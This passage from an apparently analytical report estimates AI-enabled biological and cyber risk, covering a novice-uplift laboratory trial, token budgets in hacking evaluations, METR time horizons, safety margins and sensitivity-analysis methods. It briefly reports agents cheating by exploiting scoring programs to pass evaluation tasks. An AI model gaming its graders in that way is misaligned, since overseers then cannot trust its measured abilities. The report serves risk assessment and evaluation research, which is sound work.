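Righetti considers the willingness to attack and the viability of the pathogen to be the weakest inputs. His rates of willingness imply that two or three people a year, worldwide, spend at least a month on such an attempt. Public data can hardly confirm a rate that low, although he notes that security services may know more. Experts also split into two camps over whether any known pathogen would cause an epidemic if released, so he gave little weight to the survey on this point and relied more on private conversations. A figure between the two camps'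 estimates may be wrong whichever camp is right. Both inputs multiply the whole result, so if either is ten times too high for all three groups, the risk estimate is too. The evidence on laboratory success is also thin, but researchers can at least measure it. Deaths per epidemic can be estimated from a long historical record, though the average depends heavily on rare, very large epidemics.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% in the baseline to 0.6% with AI help, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had first read Righetti's draft and reasoning, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applied a similar expected-harm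 method to biology in July 2026 and found too little evidence to support a numerical limit.

### What a laboratory trial found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI ability translates into human ability. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

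The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, one or two more in either group would have changed the ratio substantially.

The team therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The team had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, a larger share of the group with AI succeeded. But people who used AI more did no better at the one task where the team could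 check this, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

To see what the estimate for a typical task would mean for risk, suppose novices make one attempt a year, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. Expected deaths are then 2,500 a year, and they change in proportion to the novices' chance of success. The right-hand column applies the same multipliers to both groups without PhDs in Righetti's model and leaves everything else at baseline.

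| Effect on novices' success | Expected deaths a year, if all attackers are novices | Yearly chance of an epidemic, using Righetti's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2,500 | 0.16% |
| × 0.74 | 1,850 | 0.15% |
| × 1.42 | 3,550 | 0.18% |
| × 2.62 | 6,550 | 0.23% |

If all attackers are novices, the interval runs from a fall in risk of about a quarter to a rise of more than two and a half times. A fall is conceivable because the models often gave participants wrong answers. The effect is much smaller with Righetti's inputs, since most of the baseline risk comes from PhDs, whom the trial did not study. If AI also made the other two groups twice as willing to try, the upper end would rise to 0.34%, about double the baseline.

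The trial gives some evidence against a rise as large as Righetti's 10 percentage points, at least with the models of the time. The group with AI did 1.4 points worse, and a standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The comparison is loose because Righetti's threshold concerns one complete project over three months, while the trial used separate and partly simplified tasks over eight weeks.

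The result surprised most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues. Before they saw it, their median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

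The 2025 panel of forecasters expected AI to match the virologists years later than it did, while the later panel expected AI to help novices much more than it did. Both errors involve o3, which matched the virologists on the test. That result raised the median forecast fivefold, but o3 and the other models in the trial gave novices no clear advantage at the core sequence. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though. Because so few people succeeded without AI, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

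The models are also old. Participants mostly used those available in June 2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI, and it provides no direct evidence about 2026 models.

Parry and colleagues asked which results from a repeat of the trial with newer models would change the forecasts. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median risk of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's inputs produce a similar increase, since multiplying the success of everyone without a PhD by five doubles the total risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3%. The forecasters did not expect results like these soon. Their median prediction for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, though their record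 on the first trial is a reason to treat these figures with caution.

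## How estimates respond to computing power and the assumed pace of progress

The forecasts and risk models described so far start from an assumed level of AI ability, which computing power (compute) affects at two points. A developer uses training compute once, to produce the model, and whoever runs the model then uses inference compute on each task. In a risk estimate that multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, training compute matters mainly because it helps determine what the model can do at all. Inference compute affects the attack more directly, because paying for a longer run may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the price of a run limits how many attempts an attacker can afford.

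### Test results depend on the token budget

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks a few characters long, and testers cap the number of tokens a model may use on each attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised their caps in hacking tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

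AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the success rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, the same model would succeed about 17.5% of the time with 10 million. In the invented example from the start of this report, with 100 attempts a year and $10 million of harm per success, these rates would give an expected annual harm of $50 million with 2 million tokens, $175 million with 10 million and $300 million with 50 million. If the token budget isn't reported with an estimate, readers can't tell whether a low figure comes from a weak model or a short test.

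Attackers could easily afford the larger token budget. An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. The ransomware gang in the cyber model has about $1 million and makes 200 attempts a year, which would cost $2,000 a year at $10 each. A real intrusion may need far more tokens than a test task, but $2,000 is a small fraction of the gang's money.

Spending has diminishing returns, because each equal gain costs twice as much as the last. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. A criminal gang that will take any victim would probably stop near the lowest point. A state agency that wants to breach one particular electricity utility might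 spend well past it, so the two scenarios call for different budgets.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found on seven benchmarks that the effect also varies by subject. All ten models that attempted AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On a medical benchmark, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points. No single correction factor would therefore convert small-budget scores into large-budget ones.

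### The 32-step network attack

AISI's most realistic results come from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

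AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completed attacks. An analyst who used that completion rate as the probability of success would have estimated zero expected harm, whatever the number of attempts or the damage from each.

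More tokens do not help indefinitely. AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version had levelled off at a high average number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of their five models, had also levelled off, probably because it could get no further. The three models in between were still improving, so their results at 100 million tokens are only lower bounds on what they can do.

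The simulation is easier than a real attack in some ways because it has no active defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alerts, and gives the attacker network access from the start. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses results from this simulation as its proxy for AI cyber ability but acknowledges that they do not directly estimate criminals' success. In a harm estimate based on these results, a small budget makes the model look too weak, while the lack of active defenders makes it look too dangerous.

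### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

A developer can work out how much compute it plans to use in training before it has a model to test. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so a planned increase is a sensible early warning. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, includes planned increases in model size among the factors that can affect when developers need to test.

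Training compute is a weak basis for a risk estimate, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. A risk estimate that rose with training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as the riskier model.

Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. Published estimates of this gain include a factor of 3 a year, a factor of 6 a year, and a range of 16 to 60 a year. The table shows the effect each would have after two years. The last column applies the gain to a hypothetical training run that costs $100 million today, assuming the price of compute stays the same.

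| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed for the same ability after two years | Cost of the invented run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times less | $11 million |
| 6 times | 36 times less | $2.8 million |
| 16 times | 256 times less | $390,000 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times less | $28,000 |

A rule that covers only models above a fixed amount of training compute would therefore start to miss models as capable as those it was written for. How soon this matters depends on the assumed rate of progress. After two years at the lowest rate, building a dangerous model would still take a well-funded company, whereas at the highest rate an individual could pay for one. It would be surprising if the highest rates lasted two years, but even a gain of 6 times a year would allow many more organisations to afford such a model. A risk estimate would then have to account for more developers,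 some with weaker safeguards, and probably more attackers with access.

### Three rates of progress

An estimate for next year also needs an assumption about how capable AI will be by then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

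Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The table projects that figure one year ahead at each rate. It also shows how the choice of rate would affect a risk estimate, using an invented model in which expected harm is $100 million a year until AI reaches a 40-hour horizon and $200 million a year after that.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Days until a 40-hour horizon | Expected harm during the year |
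|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 44 hours | 340 | $107 million |
| 131 days | 83 hours | 228 | $138 million |
| 89 days | 206 hours | 155 | $158 million |

The projected horizons range from about one working week to about five. The harm differs much less, by about half, because the rate of progress changes only when the higher figure starts to apply. If harm kept rising with the horizon, the choice of rate would matter far more. The example also assumes that attackers use a new ability immediately, which makes the faster rates look worse than they might be.

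In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

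AISI obtained these rates with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the cap to 50 million increased the best models' 80% horizon (the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the same gain would take about 13 months. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

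### How firm the starting point is

The 12-hour figure is itself quite uncertain. To estimate a horizon, METR fits this curve to a model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. In March, METR (2026) published a study of this method, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, after correcting a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

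Counterintuitively, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it crossed 50% at longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

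Other reasonable choices also lowered the estimate. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which it had done very well. The human times also contain errors, and the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for these errors gave 7 hours 38 minutes with all the tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private ones. METR considers such corrections very uncertain and found that most alternatives stayed within its existing confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

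A horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes grows to 19 hours after a year at the slowest rate, while one of 12 hours grows to 206 hours at the fastest. These results differ by a factor of more than ten, even before considering how the horizon translates into harm. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, because lower figures for recent models would also slow the fitted trend, so the fastest rate and the lowest starting point are unlikely to occur together.

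Even when time horizons are measured accurately, equal proportional increases can represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's January figures, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, has a horizon of an hour, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 was within this easier range. This is a reason to be cautious about projecting the 89-day rate, although it does not show that growth has since slowed.

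Agents also sometimes cheat, earning a passing mark by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers check suspicious runs and re-score them where necessary. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, and four succeed honestly, two succeed by cheating and four fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if reviewers discard those runs. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the scoring rule alone could change it substantially.

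The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR's suite has none longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026, on the day it added Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. All three projections in the table are above that limit, so the suite could not reliably show which of them had come true. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as both fast-improving and harder to measure.

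### Evidence from inside the companies

Records of real work avoid some of these problems. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are well below what a 12-hour horizon would suggest, and METR has long warned that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work.

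Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that horizons on real work are also growing much more slowly than forecasters assume. The argument is based on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length they could manage at those rates at least doubled in seven months. Both readings may be right, since agents can start to succeed at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. Which reading matters more depends on the harm. A criminal who can retry easily may need only an occasional success, whereas a company that wants to hand over its research to agents needs reliability.

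METR also examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about that figure. If that is right, a forecast based only on training compute would miss most of the change in pace.

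Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Whether safety margins cover the spread

Developers can allow for such errors with a safety margin, which means acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. The margin has to cover any progress between tests and any ability that the last test failed to bring out. Repeating the tests at set steps, such as every fourfold increase in compute, limits how much progress can build up between them.

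Developers usually need to measure steps of this kind in effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency, or they would miss better training methods. This requires knowing the efficiency gain. Suppose a developer keeps its physical compute constant and retests whenever it estimates that effective compute has quadrupled. If it assumes that efficiency triples each year, it will retest after about 15 months. If efficiency actually grows 60-fold each year, effective compute will have grown about 175-fold by then.

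Testing at fixed intervals avoids that problem. Over six months, the horizon grows 1.9-fold at METR's slowest rate, 2.6-fold at the middle one and 4.1-fold at the fastest. A twofold margin is just enough for the slowest rate and a fourfold margin falls slightly short for the fastest, before any allowance for errors in the test. If the developer also tests with too few tokens, the gap could be much larger, given the sevenfold difference that AISI found between budgets. (The two factors are not strictly comparable, since AISI's figure is for 80% success on hacking tasks and METR's is for 50% success on mostly software tasks.)

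Better testing can reduce the need for a wider margin. Testing with a budget of 50 million tokens or more would remove much of the budget error, and testing every three months would limit growth between tests to about twofold, even at the fastest rate. A fourfold margin would then leave some room for measurement error, but it only works if the tests can measure the level at which a developer has to act. If the danger level is 40 hours, that level is 10 hours, which METR's suite can measure, but if the danger level is 200 hours, it is 50 hours, which is beyond the suite's range.

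Some increases in ability happen without a new training run that would prompt a test. Users can buy more tokens after release, and as prices fall, more of them can afford longer runs. Developers also improve models between releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The newer version did better on The Last Ones, which could be luck given so few attempts, but it also completed a second simulated network that no model had finished before.

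*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes monitoring the pace of AI progress to assess the risk from automated AI research. Its method establishes a baseline trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. This avoids having to predict a particular harm, but the pace is also hard to measure. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold were a doubling of the earlier pace, this interval would be too wide to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it.

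## Measuring which assumptions drive an estimate

A risk estimate can rest on a dozen or more uncertain inputs, from the number of criminal gangs to the pace of AI progress, and researchers can't investigate them all. Murray and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis to direct effort to the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimate. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis. A Monte Carlo simulation that produces a range of $6 million to $66 million is an uncertainty analysis because it shows how uncertain the result is, whereas a sensitivity analysis shows which inputs cause that uncertainty.

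### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method changes one input, leaves the others at their central values, and records the difference:

effect of input i = f(x₁, …, new xᵢ, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, old xᵢ, …, xₙ)

In an invented example, a risk model has three inputs: 100 attempts a year, a 2% chance that each attempt succeeds, and $10 million of harm per success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. With the other inputs held fixed, doubling either the number of attempts or the harm per success adds $20 million a year, and tripling the chance of success to 6% adds $40 million.

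Adding these three effects to the $20 million baseline gives $100 million. But if all three changes happen together, expected harm is 200 × 0.06 × $20 million = $240 million. The three separate effects account for only $80 million of the $220 million increase. The other $140 million comes from interactions, since the additional attempts also have a higher chance of success, and each additional success causes twice as much harm. The combined case matters most because a capable AI system could plausibly change all three inputs at once.

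Analysts often show one-at-a-time results in a tornado chart, which has a horizontal bar for each input and the longest bar at the top. Each bar runs between the results with that input at its low and high values. Suppose experts are 90% sure that the number of attempts and the harm per success are each within a factor of two of their central values, and that the chance of success is within a factor of three. The top bar, for the chance of success, runs from about $7 million to $60 million. The other two run from $10 million to $40 million.

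The chart ranks the inputs correctly, but its longest bar understates the range of possible results. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, nine in ten simulated results fall between about $5 million and $87 million. Setting all the inputs low gives $1.7 million, and setting them all high gives $240 million, but neither result appears on the chart.

Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture all combinations of three inputs as a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. All the points visited lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. The ransomware model has ten inputs estimated by specialists, and with that many inputs the equivalent sphere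 fills only 0.25% of the space.

Changing one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, meaning that each input has the same effect whatever the others are. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that fewer than a tenth used a model that was clearly linear, yet about a third relied on one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. They suggest that modellers like the method because the results are easy to interpret. Another reason is that varying all the inputs together may produce an embarrassingly wide range.

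### Elasticities

A derivative measures how much the result changes for a very small change in one input, but it depends on the units. In the example, it is $200,000 per additional attempt and $10 million per percentage point of success, and nobody can usefully compare those two numbers. An elasticity removes the units:

eᵢ = (xᵢ / y) × (∂y / ∂xᵢ)

Here y is the result, and the elasticity is the percentage by which it rises when the input rises by 1%. In the example, every elasticity is 1, because raising any factor of a product by 1% raises the product by 1%. Elasticities therefore can't rank the inputs of a simple attempts × success × harm model.

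Elasticities are more informative when a model adds several parts together. Righetti's bioterrorism model adds the risks from three groups of people. With his central values, the elasticity of the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.74 with respect to the laboratory success of biology PhDs and 0.19 with respect to that of science and engineering graduates. After all the changes he attributes to AI help, it falls to 0.21 for the PhDs and rises to 0.60 for the graduates. An analyst who calculated elasticities only for the baseline would recommend studying the PhDs, although the graduates matter more in the situation the model is meant to explore.

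An elasticity also ignores how far an input can move. If an attack step already succeeds 85% of the time, AI can raise its success rate by at most 18%, to 100%. Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts about AI's effect on steps above 85%. The number of gangs has no such ceiling, which is one reason they expect better estimates of quantities to be more useful at first than better estimates of probabilities.

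### Sobol indices

Sobol indices take account of both the model and the uncertainty in each input. They divide up the variance of the result, a standard measure of spread. The first-order index of an input is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the uncertain result, Xᵢ is an uncertain input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for a given value of that input. The index is the share of Y's variance that researchers could expect to remove by learning the input's true value. With the ranges used for the tornado chart, the index is 46% for the chance of success and 16% each for attempts and harm. These add up to less than 100% because just under a quarter of the variance comes from interactions between the inputs.

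The total index includes the interactions:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ, so this is the share of the variance that would remain if researchers knew all the other inputs. It is 65% for success and 30% each for attempts and harm. These figures add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), the two indices are equal only if the input's effect is added to that of the others. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so on a logarithmic scale both indices are 56% for success and 22% each for attempts and harm.

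Sobol indices have two weaknesses that matter for AI risk. Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a few enormous losses can dominate it. And if the inputs are correlated, the indices no longer represent shares of the variance. Correlation is likely here, since an expert who expects many new attackers may also expect each of them to be more successful.

A related measure, the Shapley effect, still gives usable shares when inputs are correlated. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 100% (*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, 2026). When inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect is its first-order share plus an equal part of every interaction it is involved in (*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021). In the example, that gives 55% for success and 22% each for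 attempts and harm.

### Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo's delta looks at the entire distribution of results instead of its variance:

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

The curve f(y) shows how likely each result is before the input is known, and f(y | Xᵢ) shows how likely each is once it is known. Delta is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the input's possible values. It is 0 if knowing the input gives no information about the result, and close to 1 if the input determines the result. In the example, delta is about 0.34 for the chance of success and 0.17 each for attempts and harm. Deltas need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a total.

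*Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019), which applies delta to the manufacture of particle-accelerator parts, lists tolerance of correlated inputs among delta's advantages. Delta also stays the same if the analyst switches from dollars to the logarithm of dollars, a property listed in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024). Sobol indices change under that switch, as the example showed. Because delta doesn't change, it is a good fit for losses that range over several orders of magnitude.

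### Shapley attribution on a logarithmic scale

Sobol indices and delta help explain why an estimate is uncertain. Analysts may also want to know why the estimate rose when AI became more capable, which is harder to work out when inputs interact, because the effect of changing one input depends on which others have already changed. For example, doubling the number of attempts adds $20 million if it happens before anything else changes, but $120 million if it happens last, taking the total from $120 million to $240 million.

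Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of (result just after raising input i − result just before)

In dollars, this assigns about $93 million of the $220 million increase to the higher chance of success and about $63 million each to attempts and harm. Murray and colleagues apply the same idea to the logarithm of total risk. The order then stops mattering, because tripling an input always adds ln 3. The formula reduces to:

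share of input i = ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ) / Σ |ln(Uⱼ / Bⱼ)|

B is an input's baseline value, U is its value with AI, and the sum is over all inputs. In the example, the logarithms are 0.69 for attempts, 1.10 for success and 0.69 for harm, so attempts account for 28% of the rise, success for 44% and harm for 28%.

These shares don't show how large the change is. A twelvefold rise and a 12% rise can have the same shares. If attempts double while the chance of success halves, the shares are +50% and −50% even though expected harm has not changed. Anyone publishing these shares should also give the totals.

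### What the cyber models showed

Murray and colleagues used logarithmic Shapley shares to explain the change in risk in each of their nine cyber attack scenarios. They compared four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success, and the harm per success. No factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be insignificant in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker never had the largest share. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that attackers who tried more often would run a greater risk of arrest, and that many lacked the equipment for more attempts.

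In the ransomware scenario for small companies, the chance of success accounts for about 44% of the rise from the baseline to AI that solves every benchmark task, the number of gangs for 34%, attempts per gang for 13% and harm for 9%. These rough shares use the simulated experts' most likely values. The team's own shares use averages, so they would differ.

They also divided the chance of success among the steps of an attack. Five steps tended to matter more than the rest: breaking in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, spreading to other machines, and causing the final damage. But breaking in, which was among the most important steps in many scenarios, had a negative share in others.

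The negative shares may be a product of the method rather than a sign that AI hinders attackers. The Shapley calculation uses averages, and the simulated experts' narrow ranges sometimes lowered those averages. Saltelli and colleagues point out that sensitivity analysis helps catch such problems, since a surprising result may reveal an error in the model.

Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta for the same four factors to study the uncertainty in total risk. No single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and they concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. That conclusion doesn't follow from this observation alone. In the invented example, no single input determines the result either, yet the chance of success has twice the delta of the others. The simulation may also have made the deltas more similar than they should be, because each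 draw uses a single expert's figures, so knowing one input gives some information about the others.

If the team's conclusion is right, it is rather discouraging, because no single research project would shrink the range very much.

### A $67.9 billion estimate and its assumptions

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues, applies the expected-harm method to cybercrime worldwide. The team estimate how much damage a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add each year if anyone could use it through a public service. They start from a baseline of $500 billion a year, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated in 2026, and divide it among ten types of attack. For each type they calculate:

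added harm = q × N × P × h

The estimated extra harm a year from each type of attack is N × q × P × h, where N is the number of attacks a year without AI, q is the additional attacks as a fraction of N, P is the chance that an additional attack succeeds, and h is the harm per success. For phishing attacks that steal login details, the assumed values are 80 million attempts a year, 20% more with AI, a 12% chance of success and $10,000 of harm per success, which gives $19.2 billion. The total for the ten attack types is $67.9 billion.

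| Attackers | Types of attack | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (least skilled) | Phishing, ready-made malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Tier 4 | Attacks using unknown flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
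| Tier 5 (most skilled) | Sabotage of infrastructure, national-scale intrusion | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |

Apart from the total baseline, most of these inputs are the team's own assumptions. They adjusted the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from unskilled attackers is a choice and not a finding. They also used single values throughout and left a Monte Carlo simulation for later work. They tested the estimate by changing assumptions separately:

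| Assumption changed | Harm added by AI per year, with public access |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| AI defences prevent 25% of the added harm in tiers 1 and 2 | $55.5 billion |
| AI defences prevent 50% of it | $43.1 billion |
| AI defences prevent 75% of it | $30.7 billion |
| Model completes the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, not 6 | $55.9 billion |
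| Model never completes it | $49.9 billion |

The baseline would have the longest bar in a tornado chart. The two values in the table are the ends of its 90% confidence interval, and every dollar figure is proportional to the baseline.

The estimate is much less sensitive to the model's measured ability. The team use Mythos Preview's 60% completion rate on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, as the chance of success for tier 3. With only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would put the total between roughly $58 billion and $76 billion. The team also multiplied success rates for the separate steps of such an attack and got 8.4%, which would lower the total to about $52 billion. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the 60% rate but don't resolve the conflict.

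So nearly three-quarters of the estimate would remain even for a model that could never complete the network attack. That part is calculated from the team's assumptions about phishing, fraud and simple malware, without any test results. The team also propose a safety threshold, which a model would cross once its completion rate for the network attack is clearly above zero. They justify it by the fact that models went from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it, and say the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. Keeping the threshold independent of those figures seems wise, since they depend so little on the test.

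The formula counts only additional attacks and leaves the success rate of existing attacks unchanged, an assumption missing from the tables. If AI also raised the success rates of existing attackers in the first three tiers to those the team assumes for additional attacks, the total would rise by $96.5 billion a year to about $164 billion, a larger effect than anything in the table.

### Which conclusions survive

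The team compare their results with $1 billion a year, a figure from a California law that applies it to a single incident. For each of five release conditions, they multiply the harm in each tier by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access. Downloadable weights get a factor of 2 because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. For vetted access, the factors range from 0.001 in tier 1 to 0.09 in tier 5, since skilled attackers are better at posing as legitimate customers.

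| Release condition | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
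| Internal use | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year holds at both ends of the baseline interval. The team find that it would still hold if AI defences prevented all the added harm in tiers 1 and 2, which would leave $18.25 billion.

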